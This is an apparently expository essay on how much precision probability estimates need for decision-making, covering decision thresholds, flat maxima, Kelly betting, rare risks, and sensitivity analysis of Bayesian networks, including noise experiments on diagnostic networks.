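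In practice, thresholds cluster at simple fractions such as 1/2, 3/5 and 2/3, because people often describe gains and losses in round numbers. A threshold is therefore more likely to fall between 0.599 and 0.601 than between 0.611 and 0.613. The café owner's threshold is exactly 0.6 because her figures are £40,000 and £60,000, which are surely estimates.

### Ordering bread for a wet day

The bread distributor in *The Measurement of Belief* also has a threshold at exactly 0.6. He must place his order by ten o'clock the evening before. He can sell at most 700 loaves if it rains and about 900 if it stays dry. Suppes gives the distributor's profit from three possible orders in each kind of weather, and the rows for probabilities of 0 and 1 show these figures. The other rows average each order's profits in dry and rainy weather, weighted by the probability of rain.

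| Probability of rain | Order 700 | Order 800 | Order 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $21.00 | $24.00 | $26.50 |
| 0.5 | $21.00 | $21.50 | $21.75 |
| 0.58 | $21.00 | $21.10 | $20.99 |
| 0.599 | $21.000 | $21.005 | $20.810 |
| 0.601 | $21.000 | $20.995 | $20.791 |
| 0.9 | $21.00 | $19.50 | $17.95 |
| 1 | $21.00 | $19.00 | $17.00 |

If r is the probability of rain, 800 loaves earn an expected 24 − 5r dollars and 900 loaves earn an expected 26.50 − 9.5r. These amounts are equal when r is 5/9, or about 0.556. When r is 0.6, 800 loaves earn an expected $21, the same amount that 700 loaves are guaranteed to earn. The distributor should order 900 loaves if the probability of rain is below 5/9, 800 if it is between 5/9 and 0.6, and 700 if it is above 0.6.

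So 0.599 and 0.601 lead to orders that differ by 100 loaves. But the wrong order costs only half a cent in expectation, out of a profit of about $21. If the probability of rain is 0.9 and he misjudges it so badly that he orders 900 loaves, he loses an expected $3.05, which is 610 times as much.

Overlooking an option can also cost more than an error in the third decimal of a probability. When the probability of rain is about 0.579, ordering 700 loaves is as good as ordering 900, but ordering 800 earns 10.5 cents more than either. A distributor who never considered ordering 800 would lose 21 times as much on such a day as one who confused 0.599 with 0.601.

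The distributor would need very accurate profit figures before he could use the third decimal of the probability. If 800 loaves earned $24.05 on a dry day instead of $24.00, the threshold would rise from 0.6 to 0.604, and he should order 800 loaves whether the probability was 0.599 or 0.601. Suppes gives the profits to the nearest 50 cents and says that the distributor can sell "about" 900 loaves in fair weather, so the profit figures could easily be off by five cents.

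### Choosing an amount

The distributor had only three orders to choose from. If someone can choose any amount, such as the size of a bet, the best amount may change with even the slightest change in probability. In that case, the best amounts at 0.599 and 0.601 differ, and the argument can no longer rely on thresholds usually falling outside so small a gap. It depends entirely on the loss from using the slightly wrong probability being small.

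Aldous and Bruss show why a small error in a probability usually reduces expected gain only slightly. If a graph of expected gain against the amount chosen has a smooth peak, a small error moves the person's choice away from the peak by a distance roughly proportional to the error. Because the curve is level at the peak, the drop in expected gain is roughly proportional to the square of that distance, and so to the square of the error, as it is under the Brier score.

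One of their examples is Kelly betting, a rule for choosing what share of one's money to bet so that it grows as fast as possible in the long run. Suppose a gambler can bet at even odds on an event with a probability of 0.5 + δ, where δ is small. If she bets a share a of her money, its average growth rate per bet is approximately

2aδ − a²/2.

Suppose a bettor can bet repeatedly at even odds on an event with probability 1/2 + δ. Her money grows fastest if she bets a share 2δ of it each time, which gives a growth rate of about 2δ². If she misjudges the probability by ξ, she bets 2(δ + ξ) instead, and the growth rate falls to about 2δ² − 2ξ². With a true probability of 0.601, she should bet 20.2% of her money, and it would grow by about 2% per bet. If she thinks the probability is 0.599, she bets 19.8% and loses about 1/2,500 of that growth.

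A small difference in probability can more easily change a decision when people bet with each other, because they can choose a price close to their own beliefs. Aldous and Bruss describe two friends who disagree about an event and trade tickets on it at a price halfway between their probabilities. If one friend gives the railway 0.601 and the other 0.599, a ticket that pays £1 costs 60p, so the first friend buys and the second sells. But in this model the number of tickets each friend trades is proportional to the advantage they expect per ticket. Someone who would buy 1,000 tickets for an advantage of 10p each would buy only ten for an advantage of 0.1p each, for a total expected gain of one penny if 0.601 is right.

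If the friends keep betting, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the one with the smaller mean squared error wins money from the other. A tiny error hardly affects the outcome when both already make larger ones. If one friend's probabilities are typically off by 0.1, for example, the mean squared error is 0.01. If rounding adds an unrelated error of 0.002 to each probability, the mean squared error rises only to 0.010004.

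Small differences in probability matter even less when betting with a bookmaker. If he buys tickets that pay £1 at 60p and sells them at 64p, a gambler should not trade at any probability between 0.60 and 0.64. A gambler who knows the probability is in that range has no reason to know it more precisely.

The square rule does not hold for every choice of an amount, as another example from Aldous and Bruss shows. Two duellists walk towards each other, each with a single shot. If one fires and misses, the other can walk up and hit him with certainty. When they are equally good shots, each should fire at the distance where the probability of a hit is 0.5. A man who misjudges his opponent and fires a little early, when the probability is 0.498, reduces his probability of winning from 0.5 to 0.498. The loss is only 0.002, but it equals the error itself instead of depending on its square, because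 his probability of winning has a sharp peak at the best distance.

### Flat maxima

Decision analysts use the term "flat maximum" for cases where a choice moderately far from the best one has nearly the same expected value. The best-known account is *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (Winterfeldt and Edwards, 1973), which discusses paying participants in perception experiments for correct answers to motivate them to concentrate and do their best. Winterfeldt and Edwards found that such payments give people surprisingly little reason to be exact.

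In one case, a participant must say which of two objects is brighter and earns one cent for each correct answer. She should name the first object whenever her probability that it is brighter exceeds 0.5. Suppose she uses a different cut-off, c, and her probabilities over many trials are spread evenly from 0 to 1. She names the object she considers less likely to be brighter only when her probability lies between c and 0.5, so her average loss is (c − 0.5)² cents per trial. With a cut-off of 0.25 or 0.75, she loses an average of a sixteenth of a cent per trial, about 8% of the three quarters of a cent she could have earned. With a cut-off of 0.498, she loses an average of 0.000004 cents per trial.

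Even a participant who picked a cut-off between 0 and 1 at random on every trial would lose at most 12%. Winterfeldt and Edwards also consider a listener who must say whether a burst of noise contains a faint tone. He says yes when what he hears exceeds some cut-off. If he moves his cut-off a full standard deviation from the best position, he loses only about 10% of his expected earnings.

These percentages make the curves look flatter than they are, because a participant who ignores the objects and guesses will still be right half the time. In the brightness task, guessing costs her only a third of the best possible earnings, so a loss of 8% is a quarter of what she would lose by guessing. The percentage also depends on the baseline for payments. If the experimenter paid half a cent for a correct answer and took away half a cent for a wrong one, the differences in earnings between choices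 would stay the same. The cut-off of 0.25 would still cost a sixteenth of a cent, but that would be 25% of the best possible earnings. The loss in cents is therefore a better guide than the percentage, and for an error of 0.002 it is negligible under either scheme.

An error can also badly mislead someone else while costing the person who makes it very little. If the listener's cut-off varies from trial to trial, an experimenter who assumes it is constant will underestimate how well the listener hears. Winterfeldt and Edwards calculate that, when a correct answer is worth one cent more than a wrong one, enough variation to reduce the measured sensitivity by 30% would cost the listener less than a tenth of a cent per trial. The listener therefore has almost no reason to keep the cut-off constant.

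Winterfeldt and Edwards conclude that finding exactly the right probabilities and payoffs is unimportant. They joke that this should drive decision theorists to despair, but suggest that if large mistakes often do little harm, this would help explain how the world keeps working despite people's poor decisions.

Their argument applies only to a large set of closely spaced options, none of them dominated. An option is dominated if some other option does better whatever happens. Each undominated option is best for some range of probabilities, so choosing it implies a probability in that range. For example, an order for 800 loaves implies a rain probability between 5/9 and 0.6. A dominated option is not best at any probability, and the argument doesn't show that choosing one costs little. Suppes's figures suggest that 100 unsold loaves cost the distributor $2. If so, he would earn about $2 less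 by ordering 1,000 loaves than by ordering 900, whatever the weather. This mistake costs 400 times as much as confusing 0.599 with 0.601, and a better weather forecast would not correct it.

Psychologists later tested whether people choose less accurately when their choices have less effect on their earnings. In one experiment, eight people saw a dot on a screen and said which of two groups it belonged to. In some sessions a correct answer paid three cents for one group and one cent for the other, so people could earn more by favouring the better-paid group in doubtful cases. When the groups overlapped heavily, moving the cut-off between the two answers changed earnings only slightly, and people set it further from the best position than when the groups overlapped less. One model assumed that people stop adjusting their cut-off once further changes would make little difference to their earnings.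 For six of the eight, it fitted the results better than a model in which the overlap made no difference.

The heavy overlap also made the task harder, so flatness may not explain the whole difference. Another cause seems to be that people like to be right, since their cut-offs tended to lie between the one that would earn the most money and the one that would give the most correct answers. In a later experiment with made-up medical diagnoses, flatness alone described early learning well, but a model of later learning also had to include the wish to be right. These results suggest that experience will not teach people an exact threshold where the rewards are flat, though the flatness also limits what they lose by not learning it.

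Analysts can also take advantage of flatness. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) rejects the common view that flatness is a curse on models of judgment. If several methods predict about equally well, people can choose the one that is easiest to build and use. Similarly, if an afternoon's work gives a probability of 0.6 and a month's work gives 0.601, the café owner should usually settle for the afternoon's estimate.

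### Risks close to zero

All these examples involve probabilities near the middle of the scale. Aldous and Bruss explicitly leave out unlikely events with large consequences, and for these a difference of 0.002 can matter a great deal.

Suppose a flood would do £100,000 of damage to a house, and a barrier that costs £200 a year would prevent it. If the probability of a flood this year is 0.001, the expected damage is £100, and the barrier isn't worth its price. If the probability is 0.003, the expected damage is £300, and the owner should buy it. The threshold is 0.002, where the expected damage equals the barrier's annual cost.

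This is not a coincidence, as the café owner's threshold of 0.6 was. When a precaution prevents the damage completely, the threshold is the price of the precaution divided by the damage. Precautions against disasters usually cost far less than the disasters, so their thresholds cluster near zero. The assumption that a narrow interval is unlikely to contain the threshold therefore fails there. If thresholds for precautions were spread between 0.0001 and 1 so that each tenfold range, such as 0.001 to 0.01, contained the same number, about 12% of them would lie between 0.001 and 0.003, but only about 0.04% between 0.599 and 0.601.

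An expected loss of £100 also looks larger to the homeowner than to the café owner. G + L is £100,000 for the flood barrier, as it was for the café, so by the same formula the homeowner loses an expected £100 if she chooses wrongly at 0.001 or at 0.003. That is half the price of the barrier, but only a trivial part of the café owner's decision.

Expected damage is proportional to the probability, so going from 0.001 to 0.003 triples it, while going from 0.599 to 0.601 raises it by a third of 1%, although the absolute difference is 0.002 both times. An insurer who covers the full £100,000 and wants to break even must charge £100 at a probability of 0.001 and £300 at 0.003. At 0.599 and 0.601, he must charge £59,900 and £60,100. The gap is £200 both times, but an insurer who charges £100 for a risk of 0.003 collects only a third of what he can expect to pay out. For rare events, the ratio between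 two probabilities is therefore a better measure of their difference.

### Long chains

Small differences between probabilities close to 1 also matter when many things must all go right. Suppose a satellite works only if each of its 1,000 parts works, and the parts fail independently. If each part has a 0.999 probability of working, the probability that the satellite works is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each part has a 0.997 probability of working, the satellite's probability is about 5%.

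The difference could easily decide whether to build the satellite. If it costs £20 million and earns £100 million when it works, its owners can expect to gain about £17 million in the first case and lose about £15 million in the second. Their threshold of 0.2 applies to the probability that the whole satellite works. The argument that small differences seldom matter depends on a person comparing the stated probability itself with a threshold. Here the owners use the stated probability in a further calculation, which turns a gap of 0.002 into one of 0.32, and a gap that wide can easily contain a threshold.

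Again, it is more useful to compare the probabilities of failure, which are 0.001 and 0.003 for each part. With 1,000 parts, the owners should expect one failure on average in the first case and three in the second. Even three decimals are too few for a good estimate here, because raising each part's probability of working from 0.999 to 0.9991 raises the satellite's from 37% to 41%.

Multiplying many probabilities together does not always make their third decimals important. If a project has five independent stages that must all succeed, its probability of success is 0.078 when each stage has a probability of 0.601 and 0.077 when each has 0.599. The ratio between the two results grows with every added stage, but it reaches 2 only after about 208 stages, when both probabilities are far too small to affect any decision.

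Whether the parts fail independently also matters. If a single bad batch of metal would make all the satellite's parts fail together, and nothing else could make any of them fail, the satellite's probability of working would be 0.999 or 0.997, the same as for each part, and its owners should build it in either case. They might learn more by looking for such common causes than by estimating each part's probability to another decimal place.

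A small difference in probability can have a larger effect when each event can cause others. For example, each person infected in an outbreak might infect two others with probability q and otherwise nobody. If q is 0.499, each person infects an average of 0.998 others, and the outbreak dies out after an average of 500 cases. If q is 0.501, each person infects an average of 1.002 others. The outbreak will still probably die out, but in an unlimited population it has a 0.4% chance of growing forever, so the average number of cases is infinite.

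Aldous and Bruss mention such critical values as another case in which the square rule fails. Two options have nearly the same value at an ordinary threshold probability, so confusing them does little harm, but at a critical value the behaviour of the outbreak itself changes. They cite work on the 2020 pandemic in which, under a fairly plausible model, no one could have told from complete data up to the start of a lockdown whether the lockdown would bring the epidemic under control.

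### Very large stakes

Winterfeldt and Edwards note a possible exception to their conclusion when the stakes are very large. A loss of only 1% in a billion-dollar decision is $10 million. The same reasoning applies to a difference of 0.002 in probability. Suppose a government must decide whether to begin a project for which G + L is £10 billion and the threshold is 0.6. If the right probability is 0.601 and the government acts on 0.599, its expected loss is £10 million.

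The loss is still only 0.001 of G + L, so in proportion the two options remain nearly equal. But choosing the wrong one can be costly, and few people would waste £10 million because it was a small share of something else. The gap between the probabilities is not enough to work out the loss, which also depends on the stakes.

When a large loss is possible, the government has reason to look for better information, but not necessarily to ask its experts for another decimal place. If it considers 0.599 and 0.601 equally likely to be right, its expected loss is £5 million whichever option it chooses, so it should pay up to £5 million to learn reliably which is right. That information may not be available, because telling the two probabilities apart from experience would take about 470,000 comparable events, and a government seldom has even ten comparable projects. A better estimate of the costs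 may be easier to get and just as useful, since a 1% error in L alone moves the threshold by about 0.0024.

### Many decisions

Small losses also add up when a person or an organization makes the same choice repeatedly. In the earlier example, the company that could buy a million railway-style tickets at 60p each stood to gain or lose £1,000, although each ticket involved only a tenth of a penny. Each expected loss is as small as the general argument implies, but the expected losses never cancel out, because no wrong choice has an expected gain.

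The number of decisions has to be very large, though. If the bread distributor faces a rain probability of 0.601 every day and always orders as if it were 0.599, he loses about $1.83 a year. A company that placed such orders for 10,000 distributors would lose about $18,000 a year, which might justify hiring someone to check the forecasts.

Repetition can also reveal the error, but a single distributor would need 470,000 days of data, and by then he would have lost $2,350. The company with 10,000 distributors would collect its data much faster if they worked in places with independent weather. The organizations that would gain most from a third decimal place are therefore often the ones best able to estimate it.

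Many people can also use the same published probability to make different decisions. Suppose a million people use the same rain forecast, G + L is £10 for each of them, and their thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. About 2,000 of them have thresholds between 0.599 and 0.601. If the forecaster says 0.599 when she should say 0.601, these people lose a penny each on average, or £20 in total, and the other 998,000 lose nothing. So even a forecaster with a million readers would have little reason to worry about the third decimal place of a probability near 0.6.

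A small error in probability matters more to a gambler with a very small advantage. Suppose she follows the Kelly rule on a long series of even-money bets, each with a true probability of 0.501. If she knows this probability, she would bet 0.2% of her money each time, and after a million bets her typical (median) fortune would be about seven times what she started with. If she believes the probability is 0.503, she would bet 0.6% each time, and her typical fortune would fall to about 1/400 of what she started with, even though every bet was in her favour.

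Her error is 0.002, the same as when she mistook 0.601 for 0.599 and gave up 1/2,500 of her growth. But the rule makes her bet proportional to how far the probability is above 0.5. She believes that distance is 0.003 when it is 0.001, so she bets three times as much as she should.

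## Using sensitivity analysis to find how much precision is needed

An error of 0.002 hardly matters to the café owner but can ruin a gambler with a very small advantage. Sensitivity analysis can show in advance how much such an error would matter. It means varying a calculation's inputs to see whether the result, or the choice based on it, changes.

The analyst starts with a rough value and a plausible range for every input. She uses the rough values to work out which option is better, then varies each input in turn across its range, holding the others at their rough values, and notes where the better option changes. If it never changes, that input probably needs no more work for this decision. She can spend her remaining time on the inputs that do change it.

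### Varying one input, then two

Suppose the café owner puts the probability that the railway will open on schedule at roughly 0.65 and considers anything from 0.5 to 0.8 plausible. Her rough estimates are that signing the lease would gain her £40,000 if the railway opens on schedule and lose her £60,000 if it doesn't. Signing then has an expected advantage of 0.65 × £40,000 − 0.35 × £60,000 = £5,000. A one-way analysis varies one input at a time.

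| Input | Best guess | Plausible range | Expected advantage of signing | Does the choice change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of opening on schedule | 0.65 | 0.5 to 0.8 | −£10,000 to £20,000 | Yes, at 0.6 |
| Gain if it opens on schedule | £40,000 | £35,000 to £45,000 | £1,750 to £8,250 | No |
| Loss if it opens late | £60,000 | £50,000 to £70,000 | £8,500 to £1,500 | No |

Only the probability can change her decision by itself, so she should work on that first. But she only needs to know which side of 0.6 it is on. If more careful questioning narrowed her range to between 0.62 and 0.68, she could stop without choosing between 0.649 and 0.651.

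A two-way analysis varies two inputs together. Varying the gain or the loss alone doesn't change her decision, but if the gain is only £35,000 and the loss is £70,000, signing makes her expected outcome £1,750 worse than not signing. With a probability of 0.65, she should sign only if the loss is less than about 1.86 times the gain. About 3% of the plausible combinations of gain and loss fail this condition, all of them with a low gain and a high loss.

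### What a better estimate could be worth

When an input could change the decision, the decision-maker still has to work out how much to spend on refining it. Decision analysts set a ceiling by calculating the expected value of perfect information, which is how much the expected result would improve if the decision-maker could learn the input's exact value before choosing.

Suppose the café owner thinks that a thorough study would leave her with a probability of 0.5, 0.65 or 0.8, each equally likely. At 0.5 she would not sign and would gain nothing. At 0.65 she would sign with an expected gain of £5,000, and at 0.8 with an expected gain of £20,000. Her average gain with the study is therefore about £8,300, compared with £5,000 if she signs now. The study is worth at most the difference, about £3,300, and a quicker study that only partly settled the probability would be worth less.

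If the study could only leave her probability at 0.599 or 0.601, with equal chances, it would be worth just £50. If it could only leave it at 0.649 or 0.651, it would be worth nothing, because she would sign either way.

Learning whether the railway will open on schedule would be worth much more, about £21,000, because she could then avoid the £60,000 loss. But she can't learn that by examining her own beliefs.

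In *A Bayesian Perspective on Confidence*, Heckerman and Jimison apply this method to a man's decision whether to bet $5,000 at even odds on a football team. If asked for the team's probability of winning, he would probably give a coarse answer such as 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. But he knows that the probability depends on whether the star player is suspended, whether the pitch is dry and whether the players will get a bonus. In their figures, the team has a 0.4 probability of winning if all three factors go against it, and each one in its favour adds 0.1. Weighting the combinations by their probabilities gives 0.53, so the bet has an expected value of $300. If he had rounded to 0.5, he might have turned it down.

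He has an hour to decide whether to bet, and could spend it examining his probability further. He thinks his new probability would be equally likely to fall inside or outside the range from 0.5 to 0.6. Heckerman and Jimison calculate that the analysis is worth about $150, so he should do it if an hour of his time is worth less than that. Thinking about the three conditions also suggests a better plan, paying for the right to wait until just before the game. He would know all three by then, and refusing to bet when all of them went against the team would alone save him an expected $140.

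### Networks of linked probabilities

The café owner can analyse three inputs by hand, but some calculations have hundreds. The best-tested case is the Bayesian network, or belief network, a diagram in which arrows link uncertain events to the events they directly influence. Each event has a table that gives its probability for each combination of outcomes of the events with arrows pointing to it. A computer combines the tables to calculate, for example, how probable a disease is given a patient's symptoms. Experts often have to supply most of the numbers.

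*Sensitivity analysis* (Coupé, van der Gaag and Habbema, 2000) uses a small invented network about a patient with a tumour. If the cancer spreads, a brain tumour and raised blood calcium become more likely, and either can lead to a coma. With the stated inputs, the probability of a coma within three years is 0.32. The table shows how three of the inputs affect this probability.

| Input | Stated value | Plausible range | Coma probability as the input goes from 0 to 1 | Change over the plausible range |
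|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour, if the cancer spreads | 0.20 | 0.05 to 0.50 | 0.31 to 0.34 | 0.014 |
| Raised calcium, if the cancer spreads | 0.80 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.22 to 0.34 | 0.012 |
| Raised calcium, if it does not spread | 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.21 to 0.78 | 0.086 |

The probability of raised calcium without spreading matters most, so the experts should refine it first. The brain tumour input has the least influence when each input is varied over the full scale, but it is so uncertain that it matters slightly more than the probability of raised calcium when the cancer spreads. An analyst therefore has to consider both how strongly an input affects the result and how uncertain the input is.

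The effect of one input can also depend on another. If x is the probability of a brain tumour when the cancer spreads, and y is the probability of raised calcium when it spreads, the probability of a coma is

0.194 + 0.15x + 0.15y − 0.15xy.

Raising x from 0 to 1 adds 0.03 to the probability of a coma when y is 0.8, but 0.15 when y is 0. A one-way analysis of x would show only the smaller effect, because it holds y at 0.8.

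### Flat and steep stretches

The probability of a coma changes in a straight line with each input. This is no longer true of every output once a doctor has observed something about the patient. The probability of any complete description of a patient is a product of inputs, one for each event in the network. A particular input x can appear in that product only once, either as x or as 1 − x. To find the probability of a disease together with the observed symptoms, the computer adds up such products, and the sum has the form ax + b. The probability of the symptoms alone has the same form, cx + d. The probability of the disease given the symptoms is the first sum divided by the second:

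(ax + b) / (cx + d).

This is a straight line if the probability of the symptoms doesn't depend on x. Otherwise it is a hyperbola, a curve that can be nearly flat in one part and steep in another. The computer needs only three calculations to find the whole curve.

Van der Gaag, Kuijper and colleagues, in *Towards Uncertainty Analysis of Bayesian Networks*, give an example that uses the same invented patient. Suppose a doctor finds raised calcium in a patient who has not fallen into a coma, and wants to know the probability of a brain tumour. Let x be the probability that someone with raised calcium but no brain tumour falls into a coma. In the network, 4% of patients have both a tumour and raised calcium, and one in five of them avoids a coma, which makes 0.008 of all patients. Another 28% have raised calcium and no tumour, and a share 1 − x of them avoids a coma. The probability of a tumour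 is therefore

0.008 / (0.008 + 0.28(1 − x)).

| x | Probability of a tumour |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 (stated value) | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.74 |

Changing x from 0.599 to 0.601 raises the probability of a tumour by 0.0003. Changing x from 0.997 to 0.999 raises that probability from 0.905 to 0.966, about 200 times as much. For this question, an expert can therefore say "about 0.6" but needs to be more precise than "nearly 1".

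*Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks* (2013) describes how to find the curve's "shoulder", the point where its slope is 1. Here the shoulder is at about x = 0.86. A small error in x causes a smaller error in the answer when x is below this point, and a larger error when x is above it.

The slope is less useful if the doctor only wants the most likely diagnosis. *Exploiting Evidence-dependent Sensitivity Bounds* (2012) points out that varying an input with a steep slope may not change the most likely answer, while a small shift in an input with a gentle slope may. In the tumour example, "no tumour" remains the more likely answer until x reaches about 0.97, where the curve is already steep. The stated value of 0.8 could therefore be about 0.17 too low without changing the diagnosis. Researchers call this room for error the admissible deviation.

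### A limit for every network

Chan and Darwiche (2011), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (first published in 2002), prove a limit that holds for Bayesian networks of any size. Changing one input for a yes-or-no event changes the log-odds of any output by no more than it changes the log-odds of that input.

Raising a single input from 0.599 to 0.601 changes its log-odds by only about 0.008. In any network, this can move an output of 0.5 by at most about 0.002, and an output of 0.9 by less than 0.001. But raising the input from 0.001 to 0.003 changes its log-odds by 1.1, which could move an output from 0.5 to 0.75.

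Chan and Darwiche give an example in which small changes do matter. Someone reports that people are leaving a building, but there is no smoke. Their network gives a 0.50 probability that someone tampered with the fire alarm and a 0.03 probability of a fire. An expert who thinks the probability of tampering should be at least 0.65 can get that result by either raising the prior probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036 or lowering the probability of a false report from 0.01 to 0.0047. Changes of this size would look trivial for a probability near 0.5.

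The same theorem shows how far an input can move without changing the output too much. Suppose an output is 0.6 and must stay between 0.55 and 0.65. An input of 0.6 can safely be anywhere from 0.55 to just under 0.65, but an input of 0.01 is guaranteed to be safe only between about 0.008 and 0.012. An output of 0.9 is less sensitive. To keep it between 0.85 and 0.95, the input of 0.6 can be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.70, and the input of 0.01 anywhere from 0.006 to 0.016. These ranges hold even for the worst possible network, so most networks will tolerate larger errors.

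### Refining only the inputs that matter

Careful methods of elicitation such as comparing lotteries take too long for hundreds of inputs, while marking a scale is quick but inaccurate. Coupé and colleagues therefore propose using the quick method first and the careful one only where it is worth the effort:

1. The experts give a rough value for every input, with a deliberately wide plausible range.
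2. The analysts vary the inputs over these ranges, singly and in pairs, and list those that change important outputs most.
3. They set aside any input that nobody can improve, because there are no more data, publications, experts or better methods of elicitation to consult.
4. They also set aside those that would cost more to improve than the improvement is worth. For a diagnostic network, they might ask whether a better number would lead to more correct diagnoses.
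5. The experts reassess the remaining inputs more carefully, and the analysts repeat the process.

Refining one input can change how much the others matter, so the analysts have to test the whole network again. They stop when the network works well enough, when further work is no longer worthwhile, or when nobody knows enough to improve the numbers.

Often most of the inputs can't affect a particular answer at all. Coupé and colleagues counted the inputs that could affect an answer in three medical networks, first with no information about a patient and then with a typical set of observations.

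| Network | Purpose | Inputs | Can affect the answer, no observations | Can affect the answer, typical patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALARM | Monitoring patients | 571 | 3 | 54 |
| WILSON | Diagnosing Wilson's disease | 162 | 6 | 32 |
| VSD | Predicting the course of a heart defect | 807 | 151 | 491 |

For a typical patient in the ALARM network, more than 500 inputs could take any value without changing the answer. Less can be ignored in the heart network, where more than half of the inputs can affect the answer. An input that is irrelevant to one question may be important for another.

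Coupé and colleagues acknowledged that they had little practical experience with the procedure. They had tried it in a preliminary experiment on congenital heart disease and were starting to use it for a network on treating cancer of the oesophagus. The procedure's logic is sound, but this limited experience is weak evidence of how many hours it saves.

### Adding noise to every input

*A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (Ng and Abramson, 2013; first presented in 1991) tested whether a network still gave good answers when random noise made all its inputs slightly wrong at once. The network diagnoses 63 diseases of the lymph system from more than 100 symptoms. The test used 60 cases with known diagnoses and five noisy versions of the network at each level of noise.

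The first study added noise directly to the probabilities, and accuracy fell sharply. The second study added noise to the log-odds and left probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 unchanged.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Correct diagnoses, noise in probabilities | Correct diagnoses, noise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| 0.005 | 90.0% | 96.6% |
| 0.025 | 78.0% | 96.0% |
| 0.1 | 61.0% | 96.3% |
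| 0.25 | 36.7% | 90.3% |

The rows exaggerate the contrast, because noise of 0.1 in the log-odds moves a probability of 0.5 by only about 0.025. A fairer comparison still shows a large gap, with 96.3% correct for log-odds noise of 0.1 and 78.0% for probability noise of 0.025. The damage in the first study therefore came mostly from inputs at or near 0 and 1. Ng and Abramson decided that varying certainties had been a mistake, and concluded that Pathfinder has a flat maximum after all. Their first study is still useful as a warning that an expert who writes 0.005 for something impossible may do real harm, even though the error is tiny.

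The best-known experiments gave more reassuring results. Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues (1996), in *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities*, studied networks for diagnosing liver and bile disease. They found that even large amounts of noise in the probabilities reduced diagnostic performance only modestly. Replacing four levels of severity (absent, mild, moderate and severe) with two (absent and present) made no significant difference.

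Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013) describe the noise experiment and try to explain its results in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (first published in 1996). They used three networks, with two, three and four diseases and between 42 and 245 events. They added noise separately to the probabilities that a disease causes a finding, that a finding appears for another reason, and that a patient has the disease in the first place. For each network and each type of probability, they made ten noisy copies at each of three noise levels. Including the three originals, they had 273 networks, which they ran 291,200 times on simulated patients.

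The noise was extreme. Even the lowest level, a standard deviation of 1 in base-10 log-odds, typically multiplies or divides the odds by ten, which would change a probability of 0.6 to about 0.94 or 0.13. Noise in the probabilities that a disease causes a finding did the most harm, mainly by making the networks more likely to miss diseases that were present.

One explanation is that Henrion and colleagues measured performance by the average probability a network gave to the truth. Suppose 70% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease. A system that gives each of them a probability of 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. (Henrion and colleagues print 0.56, an addition error.) A noisy system that gives a random half of these patients a probability of 1 and the other half 0.4 also scores 0.58, because its errors cancel out. Henrion and colleagues argue that only the average should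 matter over many cases, but they acknowledge that their measure is not a proper scoring rule. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the noise does worsen performance, from 0.21 to 0.30.

Errors in the log-odds do not cancel out so neatly, but Henrion and colleagues calculate that their effect is still small. If noise typically doubles or halves the odds of a diagnosis, the average score changes by at most about 0.021. Another reason is that most diagnoses are close to certain once all the test results are in, when the original networks gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.978. Chan and Darwiche's theorem explains why probabilities so close to certainty are hard to change.

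Henrion and colleagues warn that networks for prediction may be more sensitive than those for diagnosis. Their networks also assumed that each disease causes a finding independently of the others, and networks with other kinds of links may behave differently.

Kipersztok and Wang (2001), in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, question both the noise and the averaging. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1 or more, most noisy probabilities end up near 0 or 1 instead of near their original values. Noise of this kind poorly imitates an expert who is slightly unsure, and they argue that such experiments may be valid only at lower levels of noise. Inferring that mild noise does even less harm than large noise relies on the average probability of the true diagnosis, which they consider a poor guide when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. They propose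 checking whether the order of the most probable causes changes. In preliminary tests on three networks for diagnosing faults in aeroplanes, some networks were more sensitive than earlier research had suggested.

In *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, Oniśko and Druzdzel (2024) tested both measures. They began with Hepar II, a network of 70 variables that covers 11 liver diseases, and the records of 699 patients. When they repeated the earlier experiment, the average probability of the true diagnosis rose instead of falling, probably because the noise tended to increase the low starting probabilities of rare diseases. But when they looked at a handful of individual patients, they found that noise could change which disease was most probable.

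They then counted correct diagnoses in eight medical networks, seven of which they had built from public data. Accuracy fell in all eight as the noise increased. It fell least when the noise made the inputs too extreme, as an overconfident expert might, and most when the noise made them too moderate.

Oniśko and Druzdzel conclude that noise below about 0.2, again in base-10 logarithms, has little effect on accuracy. Noise of 0.2 would typically move a probability of 0.6 to somewhere between 0.49 and 0.70, a range about 100 times as wide as the gap between 0.599 and 0.601. The 0.2 figure is approximate, because the lowest level they tested in these eight networks was 0.5, and it may not hold for every network. Pathfinder lost eight percentage points of accuracy when the noise was 0.25 in natural logarithms, or about 0.11 in base 10. But the gap between 0.599 and 0.601 is only about 0.004 in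 base 10, far below any level that noticeably reduced accuracy. In a related study, Oniśko and Druzdzel rounded the inputs more and more coarsely and found only minimal effects on accuracy.

### Errors that the analysis can miss

Varying one input at a time can miss combinations, such as the low gain and high loss that would together make the café owner's lease a bad choice. Varying inputs in pairs helps, but a network with 571 inputs has 162,735 pairs, and three or more inputs may also interact. Van der Gaag and colleagues recommend drawing random values for all the inputs at once and recording the spread of results. In their tumour network, this showed that the probability of a tumour could be considerably higher than the original answer, but not which inputs were responsible. Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, instead start from the answer an expert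 expects and find the combination of changes to several inputs that would produce it while disturbing the rest of the network least.

Many individual cases can also change even when the average is stable. With log-odds noise of 0.1, Pathfinder's accuracy fell by only two percentage points, but in 17% of cases the noisy network gave the correct diagnosis a notably higher probability than the original network did. Other cases must have got worse for accuracy to fall. The average may be enough for a hospital, but a patient close to the point where the recommended treatment changes needs an analysis of her own case.

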